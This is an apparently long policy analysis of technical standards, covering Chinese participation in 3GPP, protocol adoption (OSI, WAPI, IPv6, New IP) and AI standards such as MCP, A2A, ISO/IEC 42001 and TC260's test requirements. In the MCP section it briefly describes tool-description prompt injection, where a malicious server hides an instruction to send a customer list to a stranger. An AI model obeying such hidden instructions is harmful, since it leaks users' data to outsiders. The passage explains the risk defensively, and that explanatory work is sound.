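Membership is the easiest measure of influence in 3GPP to count but probably the least informative, because a firm that never speaks counts as much as Huawei. ITIF found in 2021 that 128 of 3GPP's 710 members had joined through the Chinese partner body and 57 through the North American one. But 40 American members had joined through ETSI in Europe, compared with only ten Chinese ones. In October 2021 SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, counted 185 Chinese members out of 764, or 24%. Two years later, a count by company headquarters, reported in PYMNTS (2024), put China at 16%, Europe at 38%, North America at 22% and India at 9%. China's apparent fall is probably due more to how the two counts treat subsidiaries than to companies leaving.

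Attendance and chair positions are better measures. Baron and Kanevskaia collected more than 310,000 attendance records from the two bodies, covering about 43,000 people. They used phone numbers, patent records and the countries participants gave to estimate where people lived. The table shows their figures for 2014–2017 and counts vice-chairs as chairs.

| Where participants lived | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
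|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 19% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| Europe | 34% | 59% | 25% | 30% |
| North America | 24% | 17% | 38% | 61% |
| Japan | 8% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| South Korea | 8% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Rest of the world | 7% | 5% | 19% | 4% |

People living in China were underrepresented among chairs in both bodies. This is partly to be expected, because chairs need long experience and many Chinese participants arrived recently. The figures also miss part of Huawei's influence, because a Huawei engineer who lives in Munich counts as European. SESEC counted by company instead and found that Chinese organizations held the most chair and vice-chair posts in 3GPP in October 2021, with 20 against 12 for the United States and seven for South Korea. Both findings can be true, since they cover different years and define "Chinese" differently.

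Contribution counts are the closest measure of the work companies do in 3GPP. According to 2019 figures from the patent-data company IPlytics, cited by ITIF, Huawei had submitted 19,473 contributions on 5G and Ericsson 15,072. 3GPP had approved 30% of Huawei's (about 5,800) and 34% of Ericsson's (about 5,100). Qualcomm and Nokia each had 33% approved. IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023) named Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia as the leaders in both submitted and approved contributions.

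These totals count a corrected comma and a new radio design equally if both arrive as contributions. A company can divide one idea among five papers, and a rival may rewrite a proposal before the group approves it. A low approval rate does not prove that the work is poor, because a company that proposes bigger changes should expect more refusals. ITIF finds it reassuring that Huawei's figure for approved contributions, 22.9% in the 2021 data, was below its 31% share of the equipment market. That comparison is somewhat circular, since success in standards can help a company win market share.

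CircleID quotes a Chinese trade publication's 2018 claim that Chinese participants had 23% of the votes, 30% of contributions and 40% of lead projects. The quotation does not explain how these figures were calculated. However, the Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) concluded that Chinese representation in standards bodies was far from disproportionate.

It is too early to say who is winning on 6G. Slides by ATIS (2026), 3GPP's North American partner, show the main radio and system studies finishing between March and June 2027, and normative work will start only with Release 21. GreyB, which sells patent analysis, sees Huawei leading early work on AI and the core network. People's Daily Online reports in *China ranks among global leaders in 6G patent applications* (2026) that China has developed more than 300 "key 6G technology assets". None of these can be standard-essential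 yet because there is no 6G standard.

### Do Chinese companies act for the state?

In *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, Pollock and Taylor argue that China seeks to dominate emerging technologies by holding leadership posts and using procedure astutely. This applies to companies in 3GPP only if the government has a plan, can make companies follow it, and has had some success in doing so when their own interests differed from the plan. Critics usually cite national plans, subsidies, party and state ties, and coordinated votes.

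China has plans to play a larger part in writing international standards. China Standards 2035 began in 2018 as a research project on standards policy, and in October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a national standardization programme. ITIF quotes an earlier Chinese innovation plan that promises to help companies take part in or lead the development of international standards. But China also wants its factories to meet existing standards, and one of the 2021 programme's targets was for China to adopt more than 85% of international standards by 2025. Defense One therefore oversimplifies when it describes China Standards 2035 as an explicit attempt to dominate standards bodies.

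According to ITIF, the Chinese government has also paid companies to take part in standards work, and the 2021 programme proposed more subsidies and prizes. Paying per contribution would encourage companies to submit many weak ones, which would fit Huawei's slightly lower approval rate. But a government can subsidise this work without deciding what companies propose. ITIF wants the US government to offer grants and tax relief for the same activity, and that support would not show that Qualcomm was acting for Washington.

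Chinese companies' ties to the party and state vary. The state owns China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, and the party chooses their top managers. Huawei is formally private, but like other Chinese companies it must obey national security laws that leave little room to refuse an official request. State direction is therefore possible for all four companies, and quite likely for the three operators on matters the government cares about. We can't infer from this how often officials care about technical choices such as which error-correcting code a phone uses.

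Coordinated votes would be the strongest evidence, but 3GPP rarely votes on technical questions. ITIF found only five such votes over two years, one of them cancelled. Companies could still coordinate earlier, when they decide whose joint papers to sign. *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, a Chinese blog post about Huawei's polar code proposal, lists ZTE, OPPO and Xiaomi among the proposal's supporters in Reno. Three months earlier, all three had supported LDPC for the data channel.

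Profit explains OPPO and Xiaomi's earlier position better than their later one. Both companies make phones, so a code on which Huawei held many patents could cost them money. They may have changed sides because of political pressure, because they thought polar codes suitable for a different channel, or because they wanted a counterweight to Qualcomm, which already charged them much more than Huawei did. The record does not show which explanation is right. But Chinese companies were not a disciplined bloc in August 2016, when even two state-owned bodies, CATT and China Mobile, supported different codes.

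Chinese and Western companies also cooperate when their interests coincide. Qualcomm's *3GPP Release 20* lists Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile alongside Apple, AT&T, Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm as supporters of a "lean and streamlined" 6G standard with few optional features. All of them save money if there are fewer versions to build and test, so the principle was easy to endorse. The harder disputes will come when the companies have to decide whose features to leave out.

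On this evidence, Chinese companies in 3GPP behave mostly like large companies with patents and equipment to sell, though their government could direct them and may occasionally do so. New IP, which a ministry openly sponsored, is a better example of state involvement than anything in the coding dispute.

### Export controls in the meeting room

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it with goods, software or technology covered by US export law. "Technology" includes technical explanations. Published information is exempt, and 3GPP posts its contributions openly, but an American engineer who explained an unpublished detail to a Huawei engineer in conversation might have broken the law.

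Standards bodies reacted nervously. The IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing unpublished papers, and 3GPP issued a statement on dealing with companies on the list. Baron and Kanevskaia report that both organizations reversed or withdrew their statements after members objected. American companies still had to decide whether to attend and stay quiet, participate and take the legal risk, or stay away, while Huawei could carry on as before. Because companies gain influence in such bodies by doing the work, the rule was hurting the American companies it was supposed to protect.

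In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to disclose certain less sensitive technology to Huawei without a licence if they did so to develop or revise a standard in a standards organization. In September 2022 it extended this exemption to every company on the Entity List and to some software, and in July 2024 it broadened the definition of standards work. The exemption does not cover any trade that follows. A Qualcomm engineer can explain to Huawei's engineers how a proposed decoder works, but Qualcomm may still need a licence to sell Huawei a chip that uses it.

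American policy has since moved from restricting contact to building coalitions. *U.S. Moves To Lead Next-Generation 6G Technology* (South Shore Press) reports that a presidential memorandum of December 2025 told the State Department to lead diplomatic efforts to shape 6G standards. A House bill would have an ambassador coordinate support for candidates in ITU elections (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July 2026 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, launched a "Call to Action" on 6G with partner governments (NTIA, 2026). They promised to cooperate on security and interoperability for at least a year while not duplicating the work of the industry's standards bodies (IEEE ComSoc, *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence*, 2026).

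As of September, India wanted to secure 10% of global 6G standards, according to its public broadcaster (News On AIR, 2026). 3GPP does not allocate standards by country, so India will have to choose among the same imperfect counts of patents, posts and contributions to measure its success.

Chinese state media have presented the American effort as an attempt to limit China's participation, as in Beijing Review's *Competition in the age of 6G* (2026). China has a commercial reason to object. Huawei, Xiaomi and OPPO sell phones and equipment abroad, and a single world standard lets them make one product for many markets. American companies have a similar interest. In the 3G era, the United States, Europe and China promoted different radio systems, and manufacturers had to design for several.

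## Why some approved standards are never used

3GPP's specifications usually reach the market because the companies that approve them also make the phones and run the networks. At the ITU or ISO, a member can vote for a standard without having to build or buy anything that uses it. After approval, adoption still takes thousands of separate decisions by manufacturers, operators and users, who each want some benefit from the standard.

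With a network protocol, that benefit depends on what everyone else has installed. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone that can call only one other telephone is nearly worthless, and a new protocol has much the same problem at first, however good its design.

### A model with 1,000 networks

In a simple model, 1,000 networks all run the same protocol. Each gains one unit of value for every network it can reach, including itself. A new protocol offers each adopter 200 extra units through better service but costs 100 units to install. If all the networks switched, each would end up with 1,100 units instead of 1,000.

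Suppose that the two protocols cannot communicate and that a share *x* of the networks has already switched. A network that is still deciding compares two values:

staying = 1,000(1 − *x*)

switching = 1,000*x* + 200 − 100

A network gains by switching only if 1,000*x* + 100 is more than 1,000 − 1,000*x*, so *x*, the share of networks that have already switched, must exceed 0.45. The first network to switch would give up 1,000 units and get 100. Even after 400 networks had switched, staying would be worth 600 units and switching only 500.

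*Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) describes this as a recurring problem in the internet's core, where a network that adopts a better protocol alone usually harms itself. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each could catch a hare alone. *On incremental deployability* (2018) explains that such a game can settle with everyone or nobody adopting. Theory is bad at predicting which, so the paper looks for institutions that would change the incentives.

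Translators lower the barrier. If they preserve 80% of the value of each link between an old network and a new one, the comparison becomes:

staying = 1,000(1 − *x*) + 800*x* = 1,000 − 200*x*

switching = 1,000*x* + 800(1 − *x*) + 100 = 900 + 200*x*

Now switching is worthwhile once *x* exceeds 0.25. The first network to switch loses 100 units instead of 900, and if translators preserved more than 90% of the value, it would gain even if no other network switched.

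Translators help, however, only if the new protocol's own advantages justify switching to it. If it offered 60 extra units instead of 200, translators would raise the threshold from 52% to 60%, because networks that kept the old protocol could still reach those that switched. *Network Externalities, Critical Masses and Converters* makes the general point that the share of early adopters needed depends on compatibility as well as quality, so a better technology does not always need fewer of them.

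The model treats all links as equally valuable, although most networks would lose more without a connection to Google than without one to a small university. It also gives every network the same costs and ignores expectations. An operator may switch at 10% adoption if it believes that the rest will follow, and a government's announcement could create that belief.

Networks can also run both protocols side by side, as many do with IPv4 and IPv6. They then keep all their old links and only have to recover the installation cost of 100 units. But the extra benefit of 200 units may not arrive at once. If it grows in proportion to the number of other adopters, installing the protocol is worthwhile only after half the networks have it.

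*The Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (Goldberg and Liu, 2012) studies technologies that work only if every network along a path has adopted them, including guaranteed service quality. If a random 45% of networks have adopted such a technology, it will work on fewer than 2% of paths that cross five networks. Goldberg and Liu designed a method for choosing a small group of early adopters that would lead all the others to follow voluntarily. A government using this method would need to know how much encouragement each network requires, but they concede that companies keep this information private and that many are in "distant and possibly uncooperative countries".

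### How OSI lost to TCP/IP

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of network protocols, had far more official support than New IP. ISO began the work in 1977 after a British proposal, and later formed an alliance with the CCITT, the ITU committee that became the ITU-T. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States favoured OSI and opposed the internet's protocols, TCP/IP, as non-standard American technology. In 1988 the US Commerce Department also backed OSI, requiring federal agencies to buy computers that used it from August 1990. Yet by the mid-1990s TCP/IP had won out over OSI, and in 1995 the department let agencies buy TCP/IP instead.

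*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) puts most of the blame on OSI's committees. Anyone with an interest could take part, and IBM used this to steer the work towards its own plans. Delegates argued over whether a standard should say "will comply" or "should comply". The computer engineers wanted independent packets and the telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so OSI included both and became more complicated.

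TCP/IP also had free, working software. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, had paid for programmers to build it into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. Equipment makers that wanted to use OSI had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. An IBM engineer told Russell that OSI was more complete but expensive, which made TCP/IP an easy choice for a company's head of computing.

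As well as paying for software, the US government made its ARPANET contractors adopt TCP/IP. Its research agency, ARPA, stopped supporting the network's old protocol on 1 January 1983, so ARPA's contractors had to switch to stay connected. In *OSI*, an email to an internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) calls Russell's account fairly accurate but too focused on committees. He thinks TCP/IP's head start mattered a great deal, because people join a network to communicate and the bigger one lets them reach more people.

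These explanations overlap. Public money produced the free code, which made TCP/IP cheap to install, and the early users then made it more attractive to others. Slow committees gave this process time. Until 1992 the managers of the government-subsidized internet backbone did not allow commercial traffic, so for several years many businesses saw no real alternative to OSI, but its backers failed to use that opportunity. Federal money cannot be the whole explanation, because the government also ordered its agencies to buy OSI. Following that order meant waiting for products or paying more, while the subsidized TCP/IP code could be installed immediately.

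OSI's failure is harder to blame on its engineering. In 1992 several of the internet's technical leaders proposed using OSI's equivalent of IP to solve the shortage of addresses, and the engineers revolted. Russell sees the revolt as prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), in another email titled *OSI*, disagrees. He was on the IETF's steering group at the time and thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance, but he says the leaders chose it before the engineers had finished comparing the candidates. If he is right, part of OSI could have ended up carrying the internet's traffic.

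### WAPI in China's phones

China tried a more forceful approach with WAPI, a security standard for wireless networks. In 2003 it issued WAPI as a national standard to replace Wi-Fi's original encryption, which was easy to break. Every wireless device sold in China would have had to support WAPI from 1 June 2004. But the authorities had given the technical details to only 11 Chinese companies, so a foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them. An American trade group quoted in InternetNews' *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI* called it unacceptable to make foreign companies produce jointly with their Chinese competitors.

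Intel and Broadcom said they would not make compatible products. In April 2004, after a day of trade talks in Washington, Chinese vice-premier Wu Yi agreed to postpone the rule indefinitely, as eWeek reported in *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004).

China then took WAPI to ISO and asked for fast-track approval. The IEEE had already fixed Wi-Fi's security with its own standard, 802.11i, commonly known as WPA2. When ISO moved WAPI to a slower procedure, the Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting in Germany, according to EE Times. In the 2006 ballot, 86% supported 802.11i and 22% supported WAPI. InformationWeek reported that the secrecy of WAPI's security protocols was a major concern among the voters. China tried again in 2009 and withdrew the proposal two years later.

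WAPI still had some use in China. The government preferred it for its own purchases, but this had little visible effect on other buyers. The government had more influence through its approval of mobile phones. For years the industry ministry did not certify phones with Wi-Fi, and in 2009 it began to accept them if they also supported WAPI. Apple's first official iPhone in China had no Wi-Fi, and a later model had both Wi-Fi and WAPI.

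Putting WAPI in phones did not lead people to use it. A phone can connect only by a security method that the wireless router also offers, and most routers offered ordinary Wi-Fi security. The state-owned operators had to support WAPI too, but it was still rarely used. By then, 802.11i had removed the main reason for wanting it. In the model's terms, the ministry could make manufacturers pay the 100 units but could not create the 200.

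### What ITU approval would have done for New IP

An ITU Recommendation would have given manufacturers a common text, operators some reason to expect that others would adopt New IP, and governments some protection under WTO rules if they made it mandatory. But it would not by itself have made New IP cheaper to install or its services more valuable, so ETNO's objection to the cost of replacing equipment would have remained.

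China alone could not have brought adoption past the threshold. It has about 1.1 billion internet users, a little under a fifth of the world's total. Even if the model were based on users instead of networks, a complete Chinese switch would fall short of the 25% threshold that applies with good translators.

But a national network can settle on a different protocol from the rest of the world, because links within a country are often worth more than links abroad. Suppose each network in a country gets 800 of its 1,000 units of value from domestic links and 200 from foreign ones. The government orders them all to switch, and translators again preserve 80% of the value of links between the old and new protocols. Each network now has 1,060 units: 800 from domestic links, 160 from foreign links and 100 from the new protocol's added benefits. A network that disobeyed would have only 840, because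 its domestic links would fall to 640 while its foreign links stayed at 200, so after a while the government would hardly need to enforce the order.

The same mechanism could keep a country on a worse protocol. If New IP were worth only 60 extra units and still cost 100, every network in the country would fall from 1,000 units to 920. A network that refused to switch would still have only 840, so no operator would want to be the only one to refuse.

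ITU approval of New IP could have mattered in countries with few operators, strong state control and mainly domestic traffic. It probably would not have changed the internet as a whole, and New IP's guarantees on delay would normally have stopped at the border. A factory owner, by contrast, can choose the protocol for every machine without ITU approval, much as ARPA did for the ARPANET in 1983.

The ITU approved China's third-generation mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, in 2000 as one of several 3G technologies. In 2009 the Chinese government licensed the country's largest operator, China Mobile, to run it. More than 100 million people eventually used it, nearly all of them in China. Its phones also worked on older networks, so customers could still use them abroad, and foreign operators had no reason to adopt the standard.

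### How far governments can force adoption

Governments can promote a standard through their own purchases, their power to license operators and approve devices, and the infrastructure they finance abroad. Purchasing is the weakest of these when the government is one customer among many, as it was with OSI and WAPI. ARPA succeeded with TCP/IP because it controlled a whole network and could switch off the alternative.

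Governments can also use licensing to push private buyers towards a standard. Vietnam requires its major telecommunications companies to have at least 95% of their broadband subscribers using IPv6, according to VOV World's *Vietnam aims to achieve an IPv6 adoption rate of 72% by 2026* (2026). The country's overall IPv6 adoption rate had reached nearly 68% in 2025, the seventh highest in the world. Vietnam was pushing operators towards a protocol that already worked with networks elsewhere, which is much easier than asking them to abandon such a protocol.

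Exported infrastructure has spread standards for equipment that works mostly within one country. Cuba, for example, adopted China's digital television standard with Chinese equipment and assistance. Televisions do not need to exchange signals with sets abroad, but routers have to exchange data with foreign networks, so a country that bought all its routers from Huawei would still have to use IP with its neighbours. The supplier can include additional features, but the operator decides whether to switch them on. There is no clear case of a country replacing IP in this way, though equipment loans and maintenance contracts could give a supplier a lot of influence over a small operator's choice.

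### China's IPv6 rollout

IPv6 is a better test of state power over the internet because China has used its full administrative power to promote it for years. China had good reason to do so, because it had about 330 million of the old IPv4 addresses for more than a billion users. The IETF's approval had not been enough to spread IPv6 either. By 2013, almost two decades after its first specification, IPv6 carried about 1% of global internet traffic.

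Many networks could put off adopting IPv6 because network address translation (NAT) lets many devices share one IPv4 address. *Architectural innovation* (2012) argues that operators preferred NAT, although it was arguably inferior, because it worked without universal adoption. By easing the address shortage, NAT also made IPv6 less valuable to networks that had not yet adopted it.

In 2017 the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council issued an action plan for IPv6. The state-owned operators upgraded their networks, and since 2019 every newly approved mobile device has come with both IPv4 and IPv6 enabled. *中国IPv6发展报告（2026）* (2026), the annual report of the expert committee that promotes the rollout, reports that China had 869 million active IPv6 users by December 2025, 77% of its internet population. IPv6 made up 70.85% of traffic on mobile networks and 32.38% on fixed ones. All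 these figures exceeded the targets set in 2021.

The mobile figure is less impressive than it looks because mobile networks must account for only about 4% of all measured traffic. IPv6's share of that total was 33.79%, very close to its share of fixed traffic. Outside estimates of adoption were also lower. *China pushes for network upgrade blitz as IPv6 adoption slows* reported that the American company Akamai put China at 22.2% in 2024, while APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific, put it at 36.71%. These estimates use different measures, so they do not prove the official numbers wrong. APNIC ranked India first, at 79.85%. Much of India's lead came from Reliance Jio, a private operator that launched its mobile network in 2016 and built it for IPv6 from the start.

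Like WAPI, IPv6 is more widely available than used, though the gap is much smaller. By June 2026, 98% of Chinese home gateways had IPv6 switched on, but it carried only a third of fixed traffic. A connection uses IPv6 only if the service at the other end also supports it. The expert committee found that IPv6 access to rented cloud computers was at least as good as IPv4 in only 17 of the 49 zones it checked, and that some popular AI apps, including DeepSeek, sent less than 20% of their traffic over IPv6. Many NAT devices also remain. A pilot in nine provinces is meant to limit further growth in their number, according to APNIC's *China reports major IPv6 growth* (2025).

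Even public institutions were slow to comply. In August 2021, only 77 of the 155 universities in Henan province had main websites reachable over IPv6, according to the provincial education department (河南省教育厅). An official explainer on a later policy, 环球网's *六问+一图,读懂《关于推进IPv6技术演进和应用创新发展的实施意见》*, acknowledges that some companies lacked a motive of their own to go further.

The Chinese government has lowered its ambitions accordingly. Its 2017 plan, reproduced by the Shanghai news site 看看新闻, aimed to complete the upgrade to the next-generation internet by the end of 2025. A government notice of July 2021, which the French regulator published in translation as *Avis sur l'accélération du déploiement et de l'application à grande échelle* (2021), allowed about five years after 2025 to finish moving to IPv6 alone. In the latest plan, the government commits only to accelerating that move and aims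 for IPv6 to carry 42% of traffic by 2030, according to Lexiscn's *China to Deepen IPv6 Technology Innovation and Integrated Application* (2026). Gong's *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (2026) put the share at 34.55% in June 2026, so meeting the target requires a rise of less than two percentage points a year.

China's government is taking a long time to move its own networks to IPv6, even though the rest of the world accepts the protocol, it can run on the same equipment as IPv4, and manufacturers everywhere support both. A quick switch to New IP was therefore never likely.

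China is pursuing some of New IP's aims by extending IPv6. Huawei has long promoted a set of extensions called IPv6+, which according to Network Computing add path planning, service guarantees and the ability to identify which application is sending traffic. An operator can use SRv6, one of the main components, to specify a packet's route within its own network without waiting for other operators. The expert committee credits China with 88% of contributions to "IPv6+" standards at the IETF. The label is mainly Chinese, so the percentage depends on which documents the committee counts, but Chinese companies are clearly doing much of this work at the organization New IP's sponsors had bypassed. The committee's plans for IPv6+ include "intrinsic security" and complete control over data leaving a network. ServerNews' *IPv6+ с цензурой* (2026) reports a warning that IPv6+ makes it easier to monitor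 what users do online, an objection critics had also raised to New IP.

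## The kinds of AI standards and who is writing them

New IP was a format that separately built machines would have had to share before they could exchange anything. Some AI standards are like this, but a company could ignore many others and its product would still work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. It makes little sense to ask whether a state could control them all by the same method.

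Four kinds of AI standards matter most. Interoperability standards let separately built systems work together. Evaluation standards specify how to measure and report what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Management-process standards describe how an organization should run its AI work, including who is responsible and what records to keep. Safety standards set out what a developer must do before or while a system is in use, or how much risk is acceptable.

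AI standards can be classified by what goes wrong when a company departs from them. If a company departs from an interoperability standard, its product can't connect to others. If it departs from an evaluation standard, nobody can compare its test scores with a rival's. A company that departs from a management-process standard fails an audit, even if its product is excellent, and one that departs from a safety standard may be selling something dangerous.

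### How a model calls a tool

A language model produces only text. To look up an invoice or change a file, it needs the software around it to pass its request to another program and bring back the result. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of AI application and tool, so ten applications and 100 tools could need 1,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each of the 110 programs has to implement the protocol only once.

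The American AI company Anthropic published the best-known protocol for this, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant which customers have not paid. In the November 2025 version of MCP, the exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. The assistant's software connects to the accounting program's MCP server, and the two settle on a protocol version and a set of features.
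2. The server sends a list of its tools, with a name for each, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts, such as a start date and an end date.
3. The software shows this list to the model, which replies that it wants to use the invoice search.
4. The software sends the request to the server, which runs the search and returns the result.
5. The software adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its answer.

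Messages to a remote server travel over HTTP, so MCP runs on top of the IETF's protocols and does not compete with them.

The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so the owner of a malicious server can hide an instruction in a description, such as to send the customer list to a stranger. The MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. A product can therefore follow MCP's message format and still let the model delete files without asking anyone.

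In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for connecting AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. Each agent's owner publishes an "agent card", a short file that lists the agent's skills, its address and how to log in. A travel company's agent could read the card for an airline's agent and ask that agent to rebook a passenger. The airline's agent would give the task a number, report whether it was in progress or needed more information, and return the new ticket. Neither company has to reveal its model, data or internal tools to the other.

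### Measuring a filter

An ISO/IEC technical specification from 2022, TS 4213, deals with a simpler problem: how to measure a system that sorts things into classes. Take a filter that looks for dangerous requests in 10,000 messages, of which 100 really are dangerous. It flags 280 messages, 80 of them correctly. The usual measures are:

accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions = (80 + 9,700) ÷ 10,000 = 97.8%

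precision = dangerous messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged = 80 ÷ 280 = 28.6%

recall = dangerous messages flagged ÷ all dangerous messages = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

The maker could truthfully advertise 97.8% accuracy, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. TS 4213 defines these measures and covers test conditions, such as keeping the test data out of the training data. It leaves open whether a recall of 80% is good enough, because that depends on the possible consequences of the missed messages.

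Tests of general-purpose language models are harder to standardize. There is often no single right answer, and the score can change with the wording of the question, the number of attempts and the person or model doing the grading. SC 42, the ISO/IEC JTC 1 subcommittee on AI, is writing a multi-part series on testing, numbered 42119. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) gives a three-year horizon for the part on machine-learning systems that do not keep learning after release, and lists the part on systems that do as at least five years away.

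### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organization's policies and procedures for its AI work. A company that sells software for screening job applications, for example, would first decide which of its products and activities the system covers. Its managers would set a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff would assess the risks and the possible effects on applicants, choose measures from an annex of 38 controls, and justify leaving any of them out. The company would then have to keep records, audit the system and correct any problems it found.

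An outside certifier can check all this and issue a certificate. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including specialized knowledge of AI.

The certificate is evidence that the company has suitable procedures and follows them. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for the screening software, so two certified companies can accept very different risks. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, but the certificate did not show whether the company's next model would help someone build a weapon. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) complained in its *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls specific to generative AI, and used this gap to argue for new guidance.

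### Duties and risk limits

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has written one of the few AI standards with numerical limits. It issued its basic security requirements for generative AI services as a technical document in early 2024, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including content that threatens the political system, discrimination, privacy breaches and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A provider must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

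The provider must also write at least 2,000 test questions and put a random sample of 1,000 or more to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions from a separate set that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of questions from a set that it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything.

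With the smallest samples, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to the general questions and still pass. That limit may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but it would be a poor one for catastrophic misuse, because a single usable set of instructions for a nerve agent could cause a disaster.

The national standard is formally voluntary, but companies must register generative AI services for the public with the authorities, who judge them against TC260's requirements. Companies had registered 401 models by June 2025, according to the *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) from the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which works for the industry ministry.

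The European Union has taken a different approach with the most capable models. Independent experts, working under the European Commission, finished a code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to define levels of risk in advance, test their models against them and go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code sets no common limit. No standards body wrote the code, though CESI expected the Commission to request formal standards on the subject.

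### When a test acquires a pass mark

An evaluation standard can become a safety standard without any change to the test. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. It has 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, and MLCommons keeps half the prompts secret so that companies cannot train their models on them. Models receive one of five grades. The top grade requires that fewer than 0.1% of answers break the rules, while the lower grades depend on how a model compares with a set of reference models. A model graded "good" is therefore roughly as safe as its competitors, which may not be safe enough.

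Nobody has to act on an AILuminate grade, but CESI's benchmark, LMBench, has more direct consequences. CESI tested models from ten suppliers, including Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and China Mobile, and used the results to compile what it calls a "whitelist". CESI also helps select models for large state-owned companies such as Sinopec and State Grid. A 2025 national standard covers the metrics and test methods for large models, and on its own it is the same kind of standard as TS 4213. Once a supplier needs a place on the whitelist to win a contract, however, the test works as an entry requirement. Because CESI writes standards and also builds and runs the test, a supplier that thinks the metrics are wrong has few other places to complain.

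Conversely, a text on a safety subject sometimes contains no limits. SAC's proposed "Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems" covers weapons knowledge and malware, but most of it belongs with management processes because it will help organizations analyse risks and choose controls.

The IETF is working on a borderline interoperability standard. In 2025 it set up a group to agree on how a website can state whether AI companies may train models on its content. The site's owner would put a short machine-readable line in a file on the site or in the reply to a crawler, a program that collects web pages. Crawlers and websites need a common format for this to work, but the group also has to decide what counts as training, and a lot of money depends on that definition. Crawlers that can read the line could still ignore it.

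### Who leads in SC 42

SC 42 works in some depth on three of the four kinds of standard, and has done the least on the fourth, protocols between agents. By September 2025 it had 75 national members (49 full participants and 26 observers), about a third of which were developing countries. More than 800 experts took part. The subcommittee had published 40 documents and was working on another 61.

The United States provides SC 42's secretariat and its chair, Wael William Diab, whose term runs to the end of 2027 according to ISO. CESI's July 2025 report gives figures for the standards each side leads and the experts each has registered. The last row is based on the officers listed in SC 42's business plan and counts only the convenors SC 42 appoints for its five working groups and six active joint groups.

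| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards led, of 81 | 31 | 8 | 9 |
| Registered experts | over 300 | over 400 | over 100 |
| Group convenors, of 11 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The expert figures may be unreliable. The three totals already add up to about 800, which would leave almost nobody from Japan, South Korea, India, Canada or the United Kingdom. CESI may have counted people once for every group they joined.

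Even so, the United States has the most experts and leads the fewest standards of the three. CESI argues that this is because American companies create de facto standards, such as MCP and Nvidia's CUDA software, and can later have them converted into international ones. Europe's lead is easier to explain, since the EU needs standards for its AI law and has an agreement with ISO to develop texts jointly.

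Nationality is an imperfect guide here, as it was in 3GPP. Marta Janczarski convenes the working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 on behalf of Ireland's standards body, but Faveri and colleagues list her as a national standards officer at Microsoft. SAC's proposed project leader for the generative AI guidance works at Alibaba. Companies on both sides evidently consider the work worth funding.

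The editors of the early projects came from a different mix of countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists 11 reappointments of project editors in October 2020. Four went to editors from the United Kingdom, two each to editors from Germany and France, and one each to editors from India, Japan and China. None went to editors from the United States.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but leaves much of the detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, write these in a joint committee called JTC 21. A finished standard becomes a "harmonised standard" when the Commission cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law.

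In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects by April 2025, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some drafts skip the final vote if they had already passed an earlier one. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk systems (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

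EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 both cover an organization's procedures. But EN 18286 has to match a specific article of the AI Act, which protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company can satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 while focusing on risks to its own business, so ISO/IEC 42001 was not a sufficient basis for the law.

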